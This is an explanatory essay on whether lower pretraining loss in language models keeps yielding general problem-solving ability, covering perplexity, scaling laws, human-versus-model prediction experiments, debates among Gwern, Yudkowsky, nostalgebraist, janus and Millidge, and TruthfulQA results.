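# Will better text prediction keep bringing better general problem-solving as pretraining scales?

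## Text prediction, general problem-solving and the gap between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build it in stages. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to predict each next token a little better. Later stages turn the result into an assistant. The finished systems write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, although the score that guides pretraining measures only prediction. So far, models that predict text better have mostly also been better at solving problems. Whether that will continue as developers push prediction further is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without exact definitions of "predicting better" and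 "solving problems".

### Prediction loss, perplexity and the entropy floor

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, then does the same for "I really" and "I really like". The measure uses only the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at each step. Suppose it gave 1/16 to "really", 1/4 to "like" and only 1/64 to "chocolate", since many other words could follow "I really like".

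A token to which the model gives probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit and each further halving adds one, so the three tokens have surprisals of 4, 2 and 6 bits. Their average, 4 bits per token, is the model's prediction loss on this text, also called cross-entropy loss. If a second model gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/8 and matches the first on the other two tokens, the surprisal of "chocolate" is 3 bits instead of 6, and the loss is 3 bits per token. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

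Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, or e to the power of the loss in nats, so log-perplexity is the same quantity as prediction loss. The first model has a perplexity of 2⁴ = 16 and the second has a perplexity of 2³ = 8. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

Bits are the natural unit here because prediction and compression are the same task. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token's surprisal is the smallest number of bits that can store it so that anyone with the same model can recover it, and that practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the theoretical total for a long text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), accordingly describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor on a very large body of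 data, and most other methods as only ways to harness the resulting intelligence.

Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data, because a model can score well on familiar text by memorising it. The result still depends on the choice of text and on how the software cuts it into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, counts this among the measure's two obvious faults, since it makes figures from different developers hard to compare. (The other is that the measure covers pretraining alone.)

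No model can bring its loss down to zero, because text contains things that nobody could foresee. If a document records a hundred tosses of a fair coin, the best possible predictor gives each side a probability of 1/2 and pays one bit per toss; a bolder predictor pays more on average. In general, if P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's, then

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

The entropy floor, H(P), is the entropy of the text, which is the loss that remains once a model has learned every predictable pattern. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), is the extra loss from patterns the model hasn't learned. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q matches P. Nobody can calculate the floor for real text directly, so researchers estimate it from how loss falls as models grow.

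### The scaling law

A short formula describes that fall:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the prediction loss, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, is the estimate of the entropy floor. The constants a and b set how much extra loss comes from a finite model and finite data, respectively. The positive exponents α and β set how fast those extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

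If, for example, α and β are both 1/3, halving the second term takes eight times the parameters, and halving the third takes eight times the data. Training compute grows with parameters times data, so halving the whole excess over the floor takes 64 times the compute, and halving it again takes another 64-fold increase. The formula therefore implies diminishing returns in loss. But it has no term for ability, and returns in what models can do could be diminishing, steady or increasing even as returns in loss diminish.

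Hoffmann and colleagues made this form popular in 2022 with their work on a model named Chinchilla. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and as a result several early language models were trained on too little data. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount this episode in *Small-Scale Experiments* and still use the formula. They also show how much it depends on careful work. When they tried only four combinations of training settings for each size of small model, they could see no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. The Chinchilla constants describe one way of training models on one collection of text, and a better method or a different collection changes them.

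### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which may answer a question or may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. To make the model useful, developers post-train it, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, and stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

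In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it. This may be too simple, since it leaves no room for post-training to teach anything new. But the distinction between these stages complicates any comparison of text prediction with problem-solving, because prediction loss is a property of base models, while nearly every report of what AI can do concerns a post-trained model, often one with tools.

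### What "general problem-solving" could mean

One meaning of general problem-solving is matching human ability. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems in the same way as a human and as competently. It lists continual learning and reliability among the problems that remain unsolved. A less demanding meaning, and a more useful one for tracking progress, is success on a wide range of tasks, including new ones unlike the training text. This definition includes new tasks because a model that had memorised the answers to every existing exam would succeed on a wide range of tasks but fail at new ones.

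No single test captures general problem-solving. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities, and models often reach the top of its scale within months, after which it cannot distinguish a good model from a better one (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). Combining many benchmarks into a single score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, reduces both problems but treats ability as one quantity, which Ho and colleagues say it is not. In their data, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on a benchmark involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

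Different tests can also show different rates of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several metrics and found no acceleration on one of them, which uses a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of setting. If so, part of the speed-up on the other metrics reflects what developers chose to train for. Tests can miss a new ability altogether. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, remarks that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks would not have led a reader to expect the variety of things it could do.

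### Level, slope and access

The gap is the extent to which better text prediction fails to bring better general problem-solving. Writers use the term in at least three senses, and evidence of a gap in one sense is often not evidence of a gap in another.

A gap in level exists when a model predicts text very well but solves few problems. Small, old models are the standard example. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people and models at predicting the next token of ordinary web text. People did worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, both tiny by present standards, on both perplexity and top-guess accuracy. Yet the people could plan a journey or check a long calculation, which the models could not do reliably. It is less clear how much this proves. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have won by storing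 more general knowledge than any person has, and that a model can win at prediction and still be poor at planning. People also get no practice at assigning probabilities to fragments of words. Still, the result shows that a system can beat people at prediction without matching them at everything else.

Let A(L) be the ability of a model with loss L. The slope is how much A rises per unit fall in L, and a gap in slope opens if the slope shrinks as L falls. Some individual tasks show such a gap. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how average loss follows a smooth curve as training grows, while some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. On tasks that have levelled off, further falls in loss bring no improvement.

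Hu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to averaging the loss over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and that a model raises the probability it gives this token from 1/1,024 to 1/2. The model now gets the answer right about half the time, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.009 bits per token. Slightly better prediction of commas could have lowered the loss by the same amount. The same fall in loss can therefore bring a larger or smaller gain in problem-solving than before, depending on which tokens the model predicts better.

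The answer also depends on the units of measurement. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that equal steps on a combined benchmark index may not be equal steps in ability, and that prediction accuracy isn't a linear measure of ability either. A flattening slope between the two could therefore be an artefact of the units. It is safer to ask whether the model with the lower loss still performs better, and on what share of tasks, because the answers don't change with the units.

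Finally, a model may have an ability that its answers do not show, which is a gap in access. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Most of o3's abilities may already have been latent in its base model and brought out by post-training, or reinforcement learning may have taught o3 abilities that the base model lacked. Only the first would be a gap in access, and we cannot tell which happened from the two scores alone.

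### The claim as an argument

The claim that harder optimisation of prediction will pull it away from problem-solving is mainly a claim about slope. It has four premises:

1. The gap is small now. Models that predict text better are, by and large, better at solving problems.
2. Prediction is only a proxy. Developers optimise it, but problem-solving is the target.
3. Hard enough optimisation separates a proxy from its target, as Goodhart's law suggests.
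4. Multimodal training, on images and video as well as text, has already shown such a failure: models learned to predict the new data and gained little general ability from it.

The first premise has decent support as long as it concerns slope. Raschka says that log-perplexity still correlates well with the performance people perceive in real use. Lourie and colleagues rely on a stronger claim from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models trained on the same data have equal ability if they have equal perplexity, even when their sizes and architectures differ. The same-data condition limits this claim considerably, since developers keep changing their training data. A small gap in slope is also compatible with a large gap in level or access, as GPT-2 and o3 suggest.

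Few dispute that text prediction is a proxy for general problem-solving, but people disagree about how distant a proxy it is. *Will scaling work*, also from the Effective Altruism Forum, says that next-token prediction has almost nothing to do with the tasks people want done in the economy, and calls it striking that training on it works so well. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) describes the difference more exactly, saying that pretraining brings a model closer to the distribution of token sequences on the internet, which is not the same as bringing it closer to the truth.

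The argument depends mostly on the idea that optimisation makes text prediction and problem-solving ability diverge. A proxy can be imperfect without getting worse. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still tracks weight loss accurately. So someone can accept that prediction is a proxy for ability, and that it has tracked ability so far, but still reject the conclusion. They can fairly ask what would reduce loss further, if not the skills that solve problems.

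The precedent of images and video is disputed. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* treats the multimodal approach as the clearest case of misplaced faith in scale. *Beyond Language Modeling*, however, reports that adding visual data to pretraining barely worsened text perplexity, and that a model learned to navigate when only 1% of its data concerned navigation. These results count against the older worry that different kinds of data compete for capacity in a model, but they do not show that visual data improved the model's reasoning in text, which is what the precedent concerns. Even if transfer was as weak as critics believe, weak transfer between kinds of data is not obviously the same failure as a proxy that stops tracking its target when optimized hard.

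As pretraining scales, the gap may stay small, with each further fall in loss adding as much ability as earlier falls did. It may widen, with loss still falling while unfamiliar problems stay unsolved, or it may close, if lower loss brings the abilities that strong predictors still lack. The three senses of the gap need not change together. Post-training could keep closing the gap in access even as each fall in loss added less ability, and people who saw only the finished products would see steady progress.

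*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the gap between text prediction and general problem-solving stays small, the faster fall suggests that models able to do great harm may arrive sooner than older trends implied. If the gap widens, the fall in loss overstates the danger, and loss will be the wrong measure for forecasters who rely on it and for developers who adopt the shared limits on loss that Pachocki has proposed.

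## The argument that predicting text well requires solving problems

People who expect lower loss to keep bringing more ability argue that predicting some text well requires solving problems. Suppose a document has "17 × 24 =" and the next token is "408". A model that knows only that a three-digit number should follow has 900 candidates, and if it spreads its probability evenly over them, its loss on that token is almost 10 bits. A model that can multiply has a loss near zero. Multiplication is therefore one way to lower the loss, and so is any other skill that makes some piece of text less surprising. Early in training, a model has easier ways to improve, such as learning to spell. They argue that these run out, and that further improvement then has to come from the skills people use to solve problems.

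### From Shannon's guessing game to the scaling hypothesis

Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess passages of English one character at a time. From their guesses he estimated that the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. If 26 letters and a space were all equally likely, it would be about 4.75 bits, so his subjects' knowledge of spelling, grammar and the world removed most of the uncertainty. In 2011 Ronan Collobert and colleagues, whom *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes, put the gap between people and simple statistical models at 0.2 bits per character. They asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing that gap.

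OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) made the question practical. Both learned only to predict the next token. GPT-2 could still summarise text, but not well. GPT-3, with 117 times as many parameters, could translate, unscramble anagrams and do simple arithmetic when its prompt contained a few examples. Its loss was also close to the value extrapolated from smaller models.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* took this as support for the idea that, once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they need only train larger networks on more data. More sophisticated behavior will then emerge, the essay argues, as the easiest way to predict all that data. The essay follows a model through training. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character, because a computer stores each character as one of 256 possible bytes. Learning how common each letter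 is brings the loss down to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words occur together takes it below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences start to make sense.

After that, large improvements in ability barely lower the loss. Learning to follow "Janelle" with "she", instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that somebody has died lowers it by perhaps a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model that falls short of it is still missing everything difficult, including cause and effect, common sense, and what each person in a story knows about the others.

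Before GPT-3, he thought the argument was logically sound but not a useful guide in practice, since learning to reason from text might take more text than exists or models too large to build. GPT-3 changed his mind. He estimated that it had gained its new abilities by halving GPT-2's loss, but the two figures he compared, 3.32 and 1.73, appear to be in bits and nats. If so, the loss fell by only a quarter, from 3.32 to about 2.5 bits. If anything, this correction helps his case, because the same abilities came from a smaller fall in loss. But he had only one such step to go on, and he said he didn't know what a further 30% reduction would bring.

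### Whether a predictor must be more able than the writer

The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it, so a model that predicted human text perfectly would not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. His example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reads from left to right, so it must find a factor of 8,633 to predict "89", which is harder. If the primes have many hundreds of digits, any computer can still multiply them in a moment, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product in a lifetime.

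Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though the gap is smaller. The results section of a scientific paper reports something the researchers didn't know until they ran the experiment. A rapper can spend an hour on a verse, but a model predicting it has a fixed number of processing steps for each token. Predicting a writer's mistakes requires knowing how that writer goes wrong, which the writer usually doesn't know. Yudkowsky concludes that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human level, and that predicting text is a harder task than being a human.

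Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the first conclusion is right but the comparison with being human is confused. Human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and that task is just as open-ended. A physicist interpreting the output of a particle collider, for example, needs a model of particle collisions. Since neither task has a ceiling, we can't infer from the difficulty of the task how able the learner will become. Kulveit thinks ability depends instead on how a system uses its limited resources. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but we learn little about human ability from their wish to succeed. Likewise, a language model of limited size would waste capacity by learning to predict random writing errors, so it will incur the loss on them instead.

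Yudkowsky answered that he meant only that human ability is not enough to do the task perfectly, which Kulveit does not deny. So prediction has no ceiling at human level. But getting past that level could still take more training than is practical, and the argument about primes gives no estimate of how much it would take.

### Four steps from lower loss to general ability

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

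1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. Loss could fall all the way to the entropy floor.
3. A model that predicted text perfectly would have most human abilities.
4. Ability rises fast enough, per unit of loss, to matter in practice.

nostalgebraist accepts the first three and disputes the last.

The claim that loss will keep falling has good support. GPT-3's loss continued the trend set by much smaller models, and the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen faster in 2026 than in the years before. The claim depends only on someone being willing to pay for the compute, not on new ideas.

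It is less certain that loss can reach the floor. Models might get stuck when the only patterns left are too hard for them, and nostalgebraist admits that there is little evidence either way. The usual estimate of the floor doesn't settle this, because if all the models behind the fitted curve miss the same patterns, the estimate will include those patterns as noise. In Yudkowsky's list, for example, each product determines its prime factors, so the factors add nothing to the true entropy floor, but no practical model could predict large ones. Lists of large primes are rare enough to ignore, so the problem is serious only if much ordinary text is similarly hard to predict. nostalgebraist also cites Sharma and Kaplan's 2020 suggestion that progress may slow once models have learned the broad structure of the data and only finer structure remains, which only very large models can learn. Many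 of the abilities we care about might depend on that finer structure.

It is hard to deny that perfect text prediction would require most human abilities. The internet contains textbooks on advanced mathematics, arguments between leading economists, and translations between many languages. A model that could not continue one of these as well as the evidence allows would have a higher loss on it than a perfect predictor. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* sets bounds on what even a perfect predictor would know, but having most human abilities requires far less than omniscience.

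All three claims could be true and still have no practical importance. Developers will pay for a noticeable gain in intelligence if it takes ten times as much compute, but nobody ever will if it takes 10^100 times as much. The dispute is therefore about how much ability improves as loss falls, which is the slope defined earlier. Neither the entropy floor nor the abilities of a perfect predictor determine that slope.

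### What hard reasoning is worth in bits

Loss is an average over all tokens, so getting better at hard reasoning barely lowers it. If one token in 1,000 depends on such reasoning, and getting it right lowers the loss on that token by 5 bits, average loss falls by only 0.005 bits per token. For a model with a loss of 2.5 bits per token, that is a 0.2% reduction.

This can support Gwern's argument. If learning to reason lowers the loss by only 0.005 bits, a drop that small may be the only outward sign that a model has learned to reason. Each small improvement late in training could bring a new skill, so a nearly flat loss curve would be no reason to think that ability had stopped growing.

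But the same number is also a reason to doubt the argument. Training lowers the average loss in any way that works, and reasoning lowers it by only 0.005 bits. A model could save just as much by learning more names, dates and stock phrases. Gwern himself writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that a model memorises an enormous number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile, because facts reduce the loss a lot while reasoning helps with the next token only "once in a great while". If there are always more facts to learn, and they stay easy to learn, the model may never learn to reason.

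The signal is faint only on average, however. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10 billion of these hard tokens, with 5 bits to gain on each. Training also focuses on a model's worst predictions, as nostalgebraist points out, because the loss function penalises a few very bad guesses more than many slightly poor ones. Examples are therefore plentiful, but how much they have in common matters more. One general skill might help with a chess problem, a tax question and a step in a proof, in which case the savings add up and learning that skill could reduce the model's loss by 0.005 bits per token on average. If each problem needs its own trick, each trick saves only a tiny fraction of that, and a model will learn the common ones and skip the rest.

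The difference would also be hard to detect in a test. If surprisal varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 3 bits, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.003 bits, which is more than half the effect. Testing both models on the same text removes some of this noise. But nostalgebraist imagines a worse case, in which most of the abilities that matter come with a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to distinguish it from chance.

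### People and models at the same game

If hard reasoning improves prediction so little, a system might predict text better than people do without reasoning as well as they do. In *Where is human level on text prediction?* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo worried that this was impossible. He hypothesised that only a person or a human-level AI could predict internet text as well as a person does. If so, extending the loss curves to human level would give a date for human-level AI. He added that if GPT-3 was already superhuman at the task, this "pretty much falsifies the hypothesis".

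At the time nobody had a reliable measure of how well people predict text. A widely cited slide gave humans a perplexity of 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, but the two numbers came from different collections of text. The human figure was also an extrapolation, not a measurement of people's predictions. Researchers had asked people how human a set of sentences sounded, fitted a curve to the scores of some weak models, and extended it far beyond the data.

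Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Lawrence Chan, researchers connected with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then ran the comparison of people and models mentioned earlier. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes two games. In the first, a player saw the start of a random web document, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and moved on to the following token. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses. Some were Redwood staff and advisers, and the others were paid $30 an hour.

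The players were right 29% of the time. The later published version, *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, reports that GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data (the first version gave 49%). It also reports that a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, and their scores ranged from 26% to 32%.

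The second game was designed to estimate human perplexity. No person can give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so players saw a passage with two candidates for the next token, one real and one from a small version of GPT-2. They estimated the probability that the first candidate was real by choosing one of 11 values from 1% to 99%. From 1,640 such comparisons, the researchers estimated the probability that people would have given to the right token, and the resulting perplexity was again worse than that of small models. This evidence is weaker than that from the first game because the method assumes that all players share one set of probabilities, some players found the scoring confusing, and the estimate partly measures how badly people state probabilities.

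Several objections apply to both games. Players had to guess fragments of words, and when the researchers counted only whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. Roger later wrote that the first version had slightly overstated the results, though he remained confident that even the smallest models in practical use beat people easily. The result also seems to conflict with Shannon's, whose range works out to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token. But Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English and used people only as a stand-in for an ideal predictor. His subjects, his wife Mary and the engineer Barnard Oliver, may also have been unusually good at the game.

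One reader made a deeper objection, that the brain may predict language very well internally even if people cannot report those predictions. The games cannot rule this out. But it would save Kokotajlo's hypothesis only by moving human level to a number nobody has measured, so no one could use the hypothesis to predict a date from a loss curve.

The hypothesis therefore fails Kokotajlo's own test, because GPT-3 was far better than people at predicting web text but far from being a human-level AI. Gwern had already proposed a harsher conclusion in the discussion of Kokotajlo's question, when he thought GPT-3 still fell well short of people. He wrote that the whole case for pretraining would be false if a model matched people at prediction without matching them at logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world. That conclusion is too strong, because models can also beat people at prediction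 by knowing more and by judging more exactly how often one phrasing occurs rather than another. Reasoning would still improve their predictions after that. Shlegeris and his co-authors add that writing sensibly requires only one good continuation, while prediction requires a probability for every plausible one. The comparison does rule out human-level loss as a milestone, since it leaves no known loss at which human abilities should appear.

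### What larger models gained

In 2021 nostalgebraist thought the results of making models larger showed less than enthusiasts believed. In nostalgebraist's view, most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models, and greater size mainly removed noise from abilities that were already there. Larger models wrote sensibly for longer before they failed, but their failures were just as bad. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing.

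nostalgebraist also doubted the tests. With between 10 and 100 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either the prompts were hiding much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little. In translation, at least, prompts seemed to be part of the trouble. Experiments by a researcher who writes as janus suggested that the examples did not teach GPT-3 any French. They only made it clear that the user wanted a translation. A larger model may therefore score higher because it is better at guessing what the tester wants, and this can pass for a gain in ability.

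On this basis, nostalgebraist forecast that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work but would not be intelligent in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. They would produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that text would accomplish little.

janus replied that small gains in accuracy can have large effects on tasks with many steps. Say a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that chooses an acceptable token 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. The move from 99% to 99.9% lowers the surprisal of those tokens by only 0.013 bits each, yet it turns an unreliable tool into a useful one. nostalgebraist accepted the arithmetic but noted that it matters only while accuracy is passing through this range.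 Ordinary writing also takes many steps, and it had improved smoothly, partly because one odd word seldom ruins a paragraph.

The forecast began to look doubtful before it was published. nostalgebraist wrote the essay in July 2021 and published it that November, with a warning that they no longer fully supported some of its claims. In an added note, nostalgebraist cites early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Performance on some of the tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters, and the essay had said such jumps were very rare.

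GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, allowed a more direct check on how much ability improves as loss falls. A month earlier, a forecaster had estimated GPT-4's loss from scaling laws and used the estimate to predict its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reports that the forecaster expected GPT-4 to get about 20% of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6% wrong. GPT-4 thus did somewhat better than its estimated loss implied, whereas nostalgebraist had expected disappointment. This is only one exam and one model, and OpenAI had not published the true loss.

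A second forecast by nostalgebraist did worse. *gpt-4 prediction*, from late 2022, said that for at least a year businesses would use GPT-4 for much the same things as GPT-3, such as marketing copy. OpenAI was projecting dramatic revenue growth, and the post said that only one of the two predictions would come true. The revenue grew as OpenAI had projected. The post made a stronger case that nobody could predict which abilities would arrive when. GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator, and most people would have guessed the opposite order.

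In 2021, nostalgebraist correctly forecast that language models would be impactful, but was wrong that they would be banal and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. They now write software and prove theorems. It is harder to say how much of this progress came from better prediction, because the forecast was about larger language models, and today's systems also owe much to reinforcement learning. At least part of the progress did not come from lower loss, as o3's lead over GPT-4o suggests.

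## What a perfect predictor of internet text would still not do

Unlike the models compared so far, a perfect predictor would be at the entropy floor. Its probabilities would match the true distribution of internet text exactly, so the text it generated would contain mistakes as often as internet text does. Suppose that 70% of the pages that discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis repeat the myth that it does, and that nothing earlier on a page shows which answer is coming. A perfect predictor would repeat the myth 70% of the time, and its average loss on the answer would be 0.88 bits. A model that gave the truth a probability of 99% and the myth 1% would have an average loss of 4.7 bits. Further training on prediction would therefore teach the truthful model to repeat the myth.

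### Unsolved questions

AI researcher Beren Millidge extends this argument from truth to ability in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*. Internet text contains no superhuman work for a model to learn to predict. His example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. Even if a model had somehow worked out the solution, writing it down would be a bad prediction, because nobody has solved alignment and people who write about it keep saying so. A remark about how hard the problem is would be a better prediction.

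A user could not get around this by presenting the prompt as a page from a textbook printed in 2050, because a good predictor has to judge where such a page would really come from. On today's internet it would come from somebody experimenting with prompts or from a crank on a forum, and neither has the solution. A prompt can only steer a model towards kinds of writing that exist, such as careful rather than careless writing. Millidge adds that a prompt detailed enough to bring out a hidden answer might have to contain almost enough information to derive it.

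Even an ability that is common in the training text appears only when the prompt calls for it. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, an essay on self-supervised learning, describes a hypothetical model that learns to predict every recorded game of chess. The model learns to play both well and badly, and learns which openings were popular in which decade. A user may have to tell it to play as Magnus Carlsen to get its best moves. The essay also compares the several gigabytes of recorded games with the 3 or 4 megabytes that hold Stockfish, a leading chess program, and concludes that most of a predictor's effort goes into patterns nobody wants. This is a serious problem for a model of limited size, but not for a perfect predictor, which has learned the strong play along with everything else.

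### What text implies beyond what its authors knew

janus, whose experiments with GPT-3 came up earlier, takes a more generous view of prediction in the essay *Simulators* (2022). janus compares a trained predictor to the laws of physics. The same laws produce rocks and people, and the same predictor can produce a fool or an expert, depending on the prompt. On this view the ablest author in the data does not set the limit on what a model can learn. The limit is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum". If one chemist records how a compound behaves and another explains why, a model that predicts both well may be able to predict a compound that neither of them studied.

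janus's best evidence is the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict records of behavior in which each action comes with the reward that followed. Even if the behavior in the records is random, a user can ask for the actions that go with a high reward, and the model will combine the better parts of many poor attempts. This refutes the idea that a predictor can never outdo its examples. But it works because the records include rewards. Web text seldom comes with a reliable score for how good the reasoning was, so a user has no equally simple way to ask for better reasoning than the text contains.

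janus also thinks that asking for a textbook from the future is a poor way to use a predictor. A finished article presents a discovery in a different order from the one in which anybody makes it. Because a model's output can serve as its next input, a user can have it write out an investigation one step at a time. This weakens Millidge's example, which asks for the whole discovery at once. The internet contains many honest attempts at hard problems, and a perfect predictor could continue one of them. It would also predict wrong turns and abandoned attempts as often as people make them, so somebody would have to pick out the good steps.

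Millidge leaves the question partly open. He grants that text holds a great deal of evidence about the mental processes that produced it, and that a model that recovered those processes would presumably have human-level general intelligence. But he doubts whether text is enough to identify them. Suppose a million diaries show that people who drink more coffee sleep worse. Coffee may disturb sleep, or tired people may drink more coffee, and both explanations can predict the same diaries. An experimenter can find out which is right by choosing at random who drinks coffee, but a model that only reads text cannot run that experiment. The internet does include reports of past experiments, so the objection is strongest for questions nobody has tested, where a new answer would also be most valuable.

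Millidge also suggests that a middling predictor could be more useful than a perfect one. Children learning English say "goed" before they learn "went" because they apply the "-ed" rule more widely than adults do. Similarly, a partly trained model might take good reasoning further than its training text does, then lose this ability as it came to match the text more closely. Millidge gives no evidence for this, and the analogy doesn't fully support him. Children who have learned "went" still add "-ed" to new verbs. A model could likewise learn where people stop reasoning well and still be able to reason further.

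### Knowing and saying

An experimenter testing whether a mouse can learn a maze puts food at the end as an incentive. Prompting a base model provides no such incentive to show what it can do, as nostalgebraist points out. Training rewarded the model for continuing a text as its writer would have, and writers are often ignorant or careless, so part of the task is "figuring out which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now". A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the prompt looked like the work of somebody who would get it wrong.

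A fairer test first trains the model to show the ability, either on examples of the task or as part of an agent that needs the ability to earn a reward. A sceptic could reply that this training teaches the ability rather than revealing it. nostalgebraist doubts that this matters much, because adjusting only the bias terms, a small set of a model's parameters, brings the same benefits. These terms mostly make patterns that the model already recognises more or less prominent.

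nostalgebraist originally wrote that nobody knew how much of GPT-3's ability its prompts failed to reveal, but withdrew this in a later note. P-tuning, a method from March 2021, learns the prompt from examples. With it, GPT models did about as well on a standard set of language tests as BERT models of similar size, not just much smaller ones. However, nostalgebraist knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

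More recently, in *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the model's output probabilities. The relative margin averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

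These models had already been post-trained, so the result doesn't show that pretraining hides the knowledge. Recognising a right answer supplied by someone else is also easier than producing it. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have learned much more than even 1,000 samples reveal.

### When better predictors gave worse answers

If training rewards a model for reproducing human errors, a better predictor should sometimes be a worse adviser. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common false belief. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

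The best model was truthful on 58% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models in the same family were generally less truthful, even though they had lower loss. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

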